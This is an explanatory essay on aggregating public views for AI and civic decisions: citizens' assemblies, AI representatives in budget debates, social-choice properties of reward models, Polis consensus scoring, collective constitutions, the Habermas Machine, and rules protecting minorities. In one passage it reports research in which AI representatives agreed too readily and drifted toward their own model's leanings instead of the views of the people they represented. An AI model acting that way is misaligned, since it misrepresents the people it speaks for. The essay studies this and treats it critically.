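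*Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that members presented their report to the county council on 8 July 2026 and that the council formally recognised their work. Jared Mead, a councillor who sponsored the project, expected that the council would not be able to adopt everything. The plan was for the council to say which proposals it would or wouldn't carry out, and why. Even an advisory panel needs that reply to find out whether anyone listened. A one-off assembly also disbands before it can check the reply against what the county does. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* describes a standing alternative, the Citizens Council of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which gives continuing advice on health policy.

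### AI representatives

Most people will never sit on a panel, and a panel can consider only a few questions. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a way to involve more people. A language model interviews someone about an issue and then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other people's AI representatives. Another model drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

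The researchers first tried this with simulated people. In 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, the representatives agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Quick agreement among language models may therefore be poor evidence of consensus among the people they represent. The researchers then had the representatives divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead, so that more money for one meant less for another.

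They then ran 5,947 budget discussions, varying each representative's instructions, and measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the simulated person had wanted. Representatives had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Those that spoke later in each round also had more influence. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. Telling a representative to rely on logical argument instead of personal stories made no significant difference.

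When AI models represent people in a discussion, a polite person who gives short instructions could lose influence to a stubborn one, as in a public meeting. Organisers can do more about this than they could in a public meeting, because they can give every AI representative the same model and word limit and rotate the speaking order. If people bring their own AI representatives, those who can afford a better model may get more of what they want.

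In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three procedures, in random order. In one, they took part in the discussion themselves. In another, an AI interviewed them and then represented them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On a 10-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having a representative and 6.1 for the single AI.

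Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure comes from one questionnaire. Representatives closed only a little over half of the satisfaction gap on the 10-point scale, and about 40% on ratings people gave during the discussions. The fairness result is stronger, since people rated representatives and direct participation about equally fair.

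In the experiment's "direct participation," each person debated four AI agents playing other people and never talked with another human. So the experiment does not show that AI representatives come close to an assembly like Snohomish County's. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare having a representative with a discussion among humans, but they had not tried a human discussion.

Most participants thought their representative had described their views accurately. Some felt it gave in too easily, and one wrote that it had been "steamrolled". About 80% were at least moderately worried that others could manipulate such a system. People changed their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points when a representative spoke for them, slightly less than the 15.4 points when they took part themselves. A person who is absent from the discussion has less chance to learn from it, and the representative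 has to keep defending a view that the person might have dropped.

The larger concern for minorities is whether unusual views survive the discussion. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as a debate went on. Their own experiment could not test whether a real minority keeps its position, because the other parties to each discussion were simulated. People's satisfaction with their representative does not settle this either, since they may like one that speaks well even if they lose the argument.

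The interview is the most important part of the design. If a welfare office skipped it and told a model to argue as a typical claimant would, the office would be relying on an outsider's guess, just as the non-claimants did. It could instead interview 200 claimants by phone and have their representatives examine several proposed settings overnight, which would be too much work for most client councils. The claimants would still have to be a fair sample, and those who find phone calls difficult would need help. Each claimant should be able to read and correct what their representative said before the office relies on it.

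## What counts as consensus

A council that has heard from the right people still has to turn their views into one decision, and it will usually want to call that decision a consensus. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) traces the word to a Latin noun meaning concord or agreement. The Oxford English Dictionary includes unanimity among the Latin word's meanings, but modern uses are looser, so two officials can both report a consensus while describing very different votes.

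A unanimity rule requires everyone to agree, so no majority can override anybody, but one person can block any change. A supermajority rule requires less agreement. Snohomish County's assembly, for example, required 80% support. This stops a bare majority from acting alone, but it can't protect a group that makes up less than a fifth of the voters. In the town with 900 drivers and 100 slow walkers, a proposal could pass with 90% support even if every walker voted against it.

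Some groups treat a decision as consensus if nobody strongly objects to it, even if some members would prefer something else. This suits a small committee better than a public consultation, where officials would have to judge how strong an objection was and could easily mistake silence for consent. Another test requires support from each of several groups, however small the group. It protects the walkers only if they are one of those groups, so the choice of groups matters as much as the level of support required.

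The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement among people who hold different religious or moral views but accept the same basic rules, each for their own reasons. One resident may support a limit on waiting times at traffic signals because of a religious duty to the weak, another because it reduces suffering, and another because equal citizens should share the streets. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it. An overlapping consensus on waiting times could therefore survive a change in the number of drivers. But people need a more definite rule to agree on than "signals should be fair."

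### Shared values and different settings

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) gives an example in which shared values leave a decision open. (Kevin Baum is not the Baum who wrote about standing, measurement and aggregation.) An AI moderator has to decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a photograph that shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war, from a social media site. People could agree that the moderator should protect children and preserve the historical record, and still disagree about this picture. Scoring the options may not settle the question either. If removing the picture earns 3 points and keeping it earns 4, a rule that permits anything with a positive score permits both.

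The same thing can happen with a single value, as Nelson observed about fairness. If Fast delays each slow walker by 6 minutes instead of 12, a resident who thinks fairness means counting every minute equally would choose Fast, while one who thinks it means protecting whoever waits longest would choose Slow.

Baum and Slavkovik conclude that combining people's opinions cannot replace moral reasoning about how values trade off, and often moves that reasoning somewhere harder to see. A council can make the reasoning easier to see by asking people about specific signal settings and stating the trade-offs. "No one should wait more than 90 seconds, even if drivers lose a minute a day" will get less support than "signals should be fair", but the council could act on the answer. For a similar reason, Anthis and colleagues made their AI representatives divide a fixed budget after the representatives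 agreed too readily on general rules.

### The voting rule inside AI training

Many AI systems learn from human judgements, and their training method acts as an aggregation rule even if nobody chose it as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people pick the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use these choices to build a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains which voting rules this process resembles.

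Suppose the town adds a Middle setting and asks 100 residents to compare the options. Their rankings are as follows.

| Choice | 55 residents | 45 residents |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fast | Middle |
| Second | Middle | Slow |
| Third | Slow | Fast |

Under majority rule, Fast wins, because 55 people prefer it to both Middle and Slow. The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for last. Middle wins under this method, with 145 points to Fast's 110 and Slow's 45.

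A typical reward model would also put Middle first. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the share of people who prefer option *x* to option *y* from the difference between their scores:

P(*x* beats *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(*x*) − r(*y*)))

Halpern and colleagues consider an ideal case with unlimited comparisons, in which training can give each option any score. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each option's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. Raising an option's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the scores rank options by how often they win on average, which is the Borda order. In the town, Middle scores higher than Fast because it wins 45% of the time against Fast and 100% against Slow, an average of 72.5%, while Fast wins 55% against each of the other two.

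The best-fitting scores predict that about 63% of residents prefer Middle to Fast, although only 45% do. No set of scores can match all the comparisons, because Fast beats Middle and Slow by the same narrow margin while everybody prefers Middle to Slow.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the option that no group strongly objects to, which is close to one everyday sense of consensus. Middle, for example, is nobody's last choice. Critics reply that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. That is a fair worry about a chatbot's answers to political questions, but a bland signal setting may suit a town well.

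Developers often take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they train the reward model, and treat the minority's choices as noise. In the ideal case, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Fast wins two, Middle one and Slow none, so Fast now comes first. The majority vote changes the winner because it counts Fast's ten-vote win over Middle the same as Middle's unanimous win over Slow.

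The last stage of training can make such a choice matter more. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by an amount that grows exponentially with the answer's score. If a language model started out equally likely to recommend each setting, the scores in this example would make it recommend Middle 55% of the time at a training strength of 1 and 93% at a strength of 5, with no change in residents' opinions.

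### Who writes the options

With only Fast and Middle on the list, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, and Fast wins by 55 to 45. Adding Slow makes Middle win, even though all 100 residents prefer Middle to Slow. An official who wanted Middle could therefore help it win by adding an option that nobody would choose.

Near-copies of an option can also change the result. Suppose an official who wants Fast adds four slightly slower versions of it. The 55 residents rank these just below Fast, from fastest to slowest, while the other 45 rank them between Slow and Fast, from slowest to fastest. With seven options, first place is worth 6 points, and Fast beats Middle by 330 to 325. Language models easily produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the number of near-copies in the training data may depend on chance. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers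 with close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar answers must be to count as close.

Real reward models add a further problem because they score all answers using the same internal parameters, so training can't adjust each score separately. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. The model may get a few comparisons wrong, including unanimous ones, in order to fit most of them well. A public body should therefore test a trained system on cases where residents all agree, as well as on controversial ones.

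The number of questions each person answers also matters. If every resident makes one comparison and the result is an even split between Fast and Middle, the town can't tell whether people are almost indifferent or deeply divided. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these situations apart. Under those conditions, a council could find out whether it has a consensus or a conflict by asking each resident for one more comparison.

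### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem in 1951 that people sometimes take to mean that no voting rule can be fair. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, it concerns rules that turn individual rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow wanted such a rule to meet these conditions:

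- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces a complete and consistent order, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always decide. The Borda count fails the last condition, which is why Slow's presence could affect the contest between Fast and Middle. Majority rule can fail to produce a consistent order, as in an example with 23 voters that Conitzer and colleagues give.

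| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Three well-known voting methods each give a different winner. C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which resolves the cycle by ignoring the narrowest win. A council that chose its method after seeing the ballots could therefore choose the winner.

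But the theorem does not show that voting is pointless or that every result is arbitrary. In the town, Slow cannot win under any rule that respects a unanimous preference, because everyone prefers Middle to Slow. Conitzer and colleagues say the usual response is to drop the last condition and let opinions about other options have some influence. The theorem also applies only to rules based on rankings, not to rules that use extra information such as minutes lost.

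Signal settings run from fast to slow. If each resident likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite, majority rule gives a consistent order rather than a circle. All 100 residents in the three-setting example have preferences like this. Circles are more likely when a plan combines several issues, such as crossing times, bus priority and night-time noise.

Another solution is to choose by lottery. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, whose odds are set so that no single option or other lottery would beat a maximal lottery on average in a majority comparison. For the 23 voters, A would have a 3 in 11 chance, B 7 in 11 and C 1 in 11. A city that doesn't want to draw lots could instead run each traffic plan on that share of days. This wouldn't work for choosing a school's site, because the building can't be moved from day to day.

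### Agreement across opinion groups

Governments in Taiwan, Finland, the United Kingdom and elsewhere have consulted the public with Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The software uses these votes to place people on a two-dimensional map and divide them into clusters. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines these clusters as subsets of participants who tend to agree with each other.

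Polis then scores each statement by what its makers call group-informed consensus. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with the statement, and multiplies the shares together:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says the measure is meant to counter the tyranny of the majority, since even a small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low. Suppose Polis finds two groups in the town, the 900 drivers and the 100 slow walkers. The table leaves out a small adjustment that Polis can make when few people have voted.

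| Statement | Drivers who agree | Walkers who agree | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use Fast everywhere | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 0.095 |
| Use Slow near the shops | 70% | 95% | 72.5% | 0.665 |

Under an 80% supermajority rule, the first statement would pass and the second would fail, but the second has a much higher Polis score. Councils can't use the same cut-off score for every consultation, though, because a statement that 80% of each group agrees with scores 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five.

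Multiplication is also only one way to measure agreement across groups. Remesh, a similar platform, typically uses groups that organisers specify in advance, and scores a statement by the percentage of support in the group that supports it least. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two methods can disagree. With a fixed number of supporters, Polis rewards equal numbers from each group, while Remesh rewards equal percentages. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. If 42 supporters come from the large group and 18 from the small one, support is 60% in both, which is the highest score Remesh can give a statement with 60 supporters. Polis gives it 0.36, but would give it 0.43 if 30 supporters came from each group, even though that is only 43% of the large group and all of the small one.

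### Minorities that disappear from the map

The Polis score protects the walkers only if the software puts them in a group of their own. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examines 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. The software can divide people into only two to five groups, and it reported exactly two in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a group count. The median conversation had 332 participants, so a 2% minority would have been about seven people, and the software would probably have put them in a larger group.

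Suppose the software instead puts 600 drivers in one group and the other 300 drivers plus all 100 walkers in the other. If the drivers in each group split in the same proportions as before, 95% of the first group and about 74% of the second support using Fast everywhere. Its score rises from 0.095 to 0.70, while the score for using Slow near the shops falls from 0.665 to 0.53. Using Fast everywhere now looks like the better consensus, even though no one has changed their vote and 90 of the 100 walkers don't support it.

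This could easily happen, because Polis groups people by their votes on all the statements, not by how much the decision affects them. Slow walkers may agree with drivers about taxes, buses and parks, and differ only about crossings. The groups also depend on earlier results, because Polis updates them as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous grouping. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct, but a council should be wary of announcing that its residents fall into two groups.

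Blair and colleagues propose measuring how well a statement bridges many divisions instead of one. Each statement splits people into those who approve of it and those who don't, and they average a statement's results across all these splits. With incomplete votes, their rankings were more stable than Polis's. But one version of their measure, called pairwise disagreement, gives less weight to uneven splits. A statement that everyone supports scores 1 on an even split and 0.36 on a split of 90 to 10. Averaging could also hide one group's objection if only one statement in 50 separates the walkers from the drivers.

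A simpler safeguard is to report the walkers' votes separately, as organisers can do for a panel, regardless of which clusters the software finds. This gives power to whoever chooses which groups to list, but residents can see the list and dispute it, which is harder with a clustering algorithm.

When Polis chooses which statement to show next, its formula also favours those that have already received agreement. After 30 votes, a statement everyone agreed with gets 961 times the priority of one everyone disagreed with, if they are otherwise equal. A software bug removed this preference between March 2025 and July 2026, so conversations from that period may not be comparable with others. Across the conversations Gelauff studied, about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. The formula may explain part of this, and people may also prefer to write statements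 that others will like. Majority support for a Polis statement is therefore not strong evidence of an unusual consensus.

*Computing Consensus* (2026), which discusses the organisation behind Polis, argues that technologists who claim AI can save democracy also produce their own idea of what democracy is. Polis users, for instance, can vote on statements and write new ones but can't reply to each other. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

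### Anthropic's public constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis in 2023 to let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. The team recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person. After the team removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained. Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.

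The team kept statements with a group-informed consensus score of at least about 0.723. If support were equal in both groups, a statement would need about 85% in each. Anthropic's existing constitution, the list of principles it used to train its Claude models, contained 95 distinct ideas, and the team took the top statements until they also had 95. The cutoff therefore came from the length of Anthropic's document, not from a theory of consensus, and fewer statements would have counted as consensus if the document had been shorter.

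*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the result as a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. This is partly right. The smaller opinion group could block a principle, which it couldn't do under simple majority rule. But a minority that made up 10% of both groups could not block one, even if all its members objected.

Huang and colleagues also excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot tests had produced poor data. That may be reasonable for a chatbot study, but a welfare office that did the same would leave out many of the people its system affects. The team removed some suggestions that it could not implement by training a model on principles, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. A public body should still record such suggestions, since it may be able to act on them in another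 way.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's own, and did equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer. These results are encouraging, but public agreement on a rule is worth little if nobody checks that the system obeys it. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far such models follow a specific principle.

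### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind researchers introduced the Habermas Machine in 2024 to write a statement that a divided group can accept. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. Another predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses a ranked voting rule to pick a winner. In the experiments, participants then ranked the leading drafts and criticised the winner, and the machine used their criticisms to write and select a revised statement.

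More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. The initial statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but after the round of criticism the machine gave minority views more weight than their numbers alone would have given them. Tessler and colleagues add that designers could deliberately give minorities more influence by changing the voting rule.

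Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on what the statement is for. If a council wants to know what residents think, the revised statement exaggerates support for the minority's view. If it wants a proposal that most people can live with, it makes sense to give more weight to those who object. A council should decide beforehand which it wants, because a well-written statement can make a compromise look like an opinion everyone already held.

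*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an argument by Volpe that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, did not think discussion should aim at consensus, and that a system designed to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. The paper adds that endorsing a statement is not enough, and that participants should also be able to trace and contest how the system used what they said.

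An alternative is to publish several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. Such a set could show a council that a tenth of the town wants longer crossing times and why. The council would still have to choose one setting for each crossing, but it could not claim that everybody agreed.

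### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. The researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

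The 80% is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which might partly explain its agreement with people. The average could also be 80% with a dissatisfied minority, for example if 90% of people agreed with the rules 85% of the time and the other 10% agreed only 35% of the time.

OpenAI's staff decided what to do with the results. They adopted some changes, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they were not feasible. They did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what the participants had meant. OpenAI acknowledged that disagreements among participants were important but left them for future research, so the exercise is better evidence of what participants had in common than of how to settle their conflicts.

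*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same participants, examined the reasons for their preferences. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. The researchers published a full list of about 15,000 usable criteria for 986 prompts, and a core list of at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. They warn that the core list often reflects participants' dominant views.

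Scores based on either list correctly predicted an individual's preference between two answers a little over 60% of the time. They matched the crowd's overall ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. The researchers produced that ranking by averaging each answer's position in people's individual rankings, which gives the same result as a Borda count. Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to combine preferences, and that any one score builds in a particular compromise.

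One of their prompts asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal. In the full list, one criterion called for relevant Islamic context, another for no moral or religious commentary, and others for discussion of the effects on women. The core list kept gender equality but dropped the Islamic context. A reader of the core list would see four compatible criteria and no sign that participants had disagreed about religion. A welfare office that trained a chatbot on a list like this would need to keep the full version too, because the criteria that mattered most to a minority of claimants might appear only there.

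## How minorities can be protected from majority decisions

When people can't agree, a council usually takes a vote and lets the larger side win. The case for this is strong. Christiano (1990), in *Political Equality*, borrows an example in which five people in a train compartment have to decide whether to allow smoking. Each has one vote, and three votes either way settle the matter. The result would be the same if any two people swapped votes, so nobody's vote counts for more. Neither option needs more votes than the other, so people who want a change have the same chance as people who don't. Christiano cites Kenneth May's theorem that, for choices between two options, simple majority rule is the only method that treats voters and options equally in these ways, always gives a result, and lets a single extra vote break a tie.

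The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Peter Singer's argument that people who insist on their own way about something they share are each claiming to be dictator over it. They can't all be dictator, so Singer sees an equal say for everyone as a fair compromise between their claims.

Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, accepts that majority rule serves political equality under certain formal conditions, but denies that equality always requires it. Some lotteries also treat voters equally (*Abizadeh on Majoritarianism*, 2021). The town could draw one ballot at random and follow it, and then Slow would win a tenth of the time. Majority rule has the advantage of giving every voter the greatest possible chance of changing the result, but only if we know nothing about how the others will vote, and people in a real town often know this very well.

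### Groups that lose every vote

A persistent minority is a group that the majority outvotes on issue after issue. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano, 2011) says this usually happens when a society divides into groups with few preferences in common, so that the larger group can always win without compromising. The slow walkers would be a persistent minority if the town also voted on benches, kerbs and bus stops, and the drivers won every time. The walkers couldn't bargain for the drivers' support, because the drivers would already be winning every vote and have no reason to trade.

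Christiano thinks a vote has less authority when the same group always loses. People need a say because others tend to misjudge their interests, because they want to feel at home in their society, and because a say shows that others regard them as equals. A group that always loses gets few of these benefits, even if officials count its votes fairly. This violates Christiano's principle of "public equality", which requires that people can see that society treats them as equals. Christiano suggests giving the group partial self-government or strong rights to be consulted.

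Abizadeh explains the unfairness through "the power of numbers". On this view, a driver has more power than a slow walker because whatever leads one driver to want something usually leads hundreds of other drivers to want it too. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, doubt that this is power. If one driver switched to Slow, the other 899 would still vote for Fast, and that driver would lose, just as the walkers do. They compare the argument to crediting a man with power over the weather because he prays for rain only on days when rain is forecast.

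Ingham and Kolodny's objection is convincing as a point about individual power, but the minority still has a complaint. They imagine 2,000,001 white voters who repeatedly outvote 1,000,000 black voters to keep white supremacy in place. The black voters can complain that the policy oppresses them, or that as a group they can never change the result. They can make either complaint without showing that each black voter has less power than each white voter.

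*Abizadeh on Majoritarianism* replies that democracy does not guarantee fair outcomes. On its account, democracy lets the majority get what it wants, as long as everyone keeps equal political rights. A minority that keeps losing may have good reasons to resist, but they are not democratic reasons. Even if that is the right way to use the word "democracy", a public body has other duties to the people it serves, so a council would still have to decide how to treat the walkers.

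### From one vote to millions of decisions

An AI system can multiply the effect of losing a single vote. Suppose a council votes once to have traffic-signal software save drivers as much time as possible. Pedestrians have lost one vote, but the software applies the result in every signal cycle. If each cycle lasts 90 seconds, a junction goes through 960 cycles a day, and ten junctions go through about 3.5 million a year. A police officer directing traffic might stop the cars for someone struggling to cross, and a councillor who voted against pedestrians on signals might support them on benches a month later. A fixed objective includes no such exceptions unless somebody adds them.

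The effects can also build up. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) describes a model that gives less help to students with poor results, which keeps their results poor and confirms the model's prediction. Ahn therefore recommends judging a system over the whole time it runs, as well as decision by decision.

The same could happen at the crossings. Fast saves the drivers a total of 900 minutes a day but makes the walkers wait a total of 1,200 minutes longer. If 26 walkers found the waits too long and stopped going out, the extra waiting for the other 74 would total only 888 minutes. A yearly review based on recorded waiting times would then show a net saving of time, because some of the people Fast harmed had stopped going out.

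### Five protections at ten junctions

Suppose the town has ten equal junctions and can choose a setting for each. Each day, the fast setting at one junction saves each driver 0.1 minutes and delays each slow walker by 1.2 minutes. The table compares majority rule with five ways to protect the walkers. The last row assumes that a slow walker is crossing in one out of ten signal cycles.

| Rule | Junctions on Fast | Each driver saves per day | Each slow walker loses per day |
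|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote at each junction | 10 | 1 minute | 12 minutes |
| Rights floor: nobody may lose more than 6 minutes | 5 | 0.5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Veto for the walkers | Same as before the vote | Depends on the old settings | Depends on the old settings |
| Best result for the worst-off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional shares | 9 | 0.9 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Slow only when a slow walker is crossing | 10, with exceptions | 0.9 minutes | 0 |

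### A rights floor

A rights floor is a minimum that every person is guaranteed and that no vote or average may lower. Engineers can write it as a constraint, which is a condition that any solution has to meet before its score matters:

maximise the time drivers save, subject to Lᵢ ≤ 6 for every person *i*

Here Lᵢ is how many minutes a day person *i* loses compared with Slow. Ahn proposes the same order for AI in general, so that officials compare cost and accuracy only among options that respect minimum rights.

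A penalty in the score is weaker than a constraint, because a large enough benefit to other people can outweigh it. Suppose the software counts drivers' time and subtracts 10 minutes for each walker who loses more than 10. With 100 walkers, the penalty is 1,000 minutes, which outweighs the 900 that drivers would save. If the town grew to 1,100 drivers, Fast would win again, although nothing had improved for the walkers. A constraint gives the same protection however many drivers there are.

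Christiano argues that a clear violation of basic rights cancels a vote's authority rather than merely counting against it. In his example, a legislature bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision carried some weight, the will of the whole legislature would presumably outweigh such a small harm to one person, yet the decision seems to have no authority.

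The usual objection to a floor is that somebody has to choose the number. A 6-minute limit also lets the software keep pedestrians waiting the full 6 minutes, even if drivers gain very little. And a floor protects people only from the harms it measures, so a limit on waiting doesn't protect a pedestrian who is still in the road when the light changes. Two floors can also conflict. At a busy junction, it may be impossible to meet both a limit on pedestrian waiting and a limit on ambulance delays. The council should decide in advance which limit the software should relax.

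### Vetoes and supermajorities

A veto lets a group block a change, and a supermajority rule gives the same power to any group above a certain size. A town could build either into its traffic signals by locking the software's objective until the veto holders or the required supermajority approved a new one. Because the walkers are a tenth of the town, only a supermajority threshold above 90% would protect them, and it would also let any other tenth of the town block any change.

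The problem, as Christiano's essay on political equality explains, is that a rule requiring more than a majority needs a default for when nobody reaches the threshold, which gives an advantage to whoever prefers that default. A veto gives the walkers everything they want if the town already uses Slow, but it is useless to them if the town uses Fast. The same threshold would then stop them from getting Slow even if most of the town were on their side. The council could make settings expire every two years, but it would then have to choose what replaced them, and that choice would also favour one side.

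In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) would allow a minority veto only to protect fundamental rights or the democratic process. They object to the US Senate filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block ordinary laws, because senators routinely use it to defend their party's interests. By this standard, the walkers could veto removing a safe crossing but not shortening a green light by two seconds.

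The consultation rights that Christiano suggests are a milder alternative. The council might have to ask the walkers before changing a setting, wait a month, and publish its reply. This would put little burden on the majority, but it may achieve little if the drivers read the walkers' answer and then vote as they had planned.

### Putting the worst-off first

Maximin is the rule of choosing whichever option is best for the person who does worst under it. Its name is short for "maximise the minimum", and in software it replaces the total in the objective:

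choose the setting with the largest value of min(W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ)

where Wᵢ measures how well off person *i* would be. Suppose that drivers have about 100 spare minutes a day and slow walkers have 25 under Slow but only 13 under Fast at all ten junctions. Maximin picks Slow everywhere, because 25 is more than 13.

The idea resembles Rawls's difference principle, which accepts social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the most disadvantaged. Ahn concludes from Rawls that people who assess an AI system should check how it affects the worst-off group, not just its average performance. Such a check is easier to accept than maximin as an objective. Rawls designed the principle for a society's basic institutions, and it gives strange results when a town applies it to one set of traffic lights. Maximin would still choose Slow if Fast delayed each walker by one second and saved each driver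 an hour.

The outcome also depends on how the town measures who is worst off. Over one signal cycle, the worst-off person may be a driver who has just missed a green light. Over a whole day it is a slow walker, and over a lifetime it might be a driver who works nights and can barely pay the rent. Because maximin depends only on the lowest value, a single faulty sensor reporting an endless wait could also determine the timing of the town's signals. Using the average for the worst-off tenth of people would reduce this risk and give some weight to how many people in that group are affected.

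### A proportional share of decisions

Majority rule sets all ten junctions to Fast, because the drivers win by 90% to 10% at each one. Proportionality treats the ten junctions as one package and divides them according to each side's support, so nine go to Fast and one to Slow. Nobody has to name the walkers as a special group, because any tenth of the town that agreed on a setting would get a junction.

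*Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) compares two ways to calculate such shares, both from the 1890s. Under Thorvald Thiele's rule, each voter adds 1 point to a package for the first item they approve of, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on, and the package with the most points wins. After nine Fast junctions, a tenth would add 900 × 1/10 = 90 points, while a first Slow junction would add 100, so the walkers get the tenth junction. Edvard Phragmén's rule gives all voters the same steady income of imaginary money, and the supporters of an item buy it as soon as they can afford it together. If each resident receives €1 in total and a junction costs €100, the drivers buy nine and the walkers buy one.

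The two rules agree here because the drivers and the walkers share no favourite settings. Peters and Skowron show that the rules can differ when groups' preferences overlap. In their example, six voters fill 12 places from 15 candidates, much as if six neighbourhoods of equal size proposed 15 new crossings and the city could build 12. Neighbourhoods A, B and C all want the same three crossings, and each wants one more of its own. D, E and F each want three crossings that nobody else wants.

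| Rule | Crossings each of A, B and C gets | Crossings each of D, E and F gets |
|---|---|---|
| Thiele | 3 | 3 |
| Phragmén | 4 | 2 |

Thiele's rule shares out welfare, which Peters and Skowron measure by how many approved items each voter gets, while Phragmén's rule shares out power. Under Phragmén's rule, A, B and C control half of the 12 choices because they have half the population, and they get more from their half because they can share three crossings. D, E and F could complain that they have fewer crossings only because of where they live. Under Thiele's rule, A, B and C could complain that they would have done better deciding alone with half the budget.

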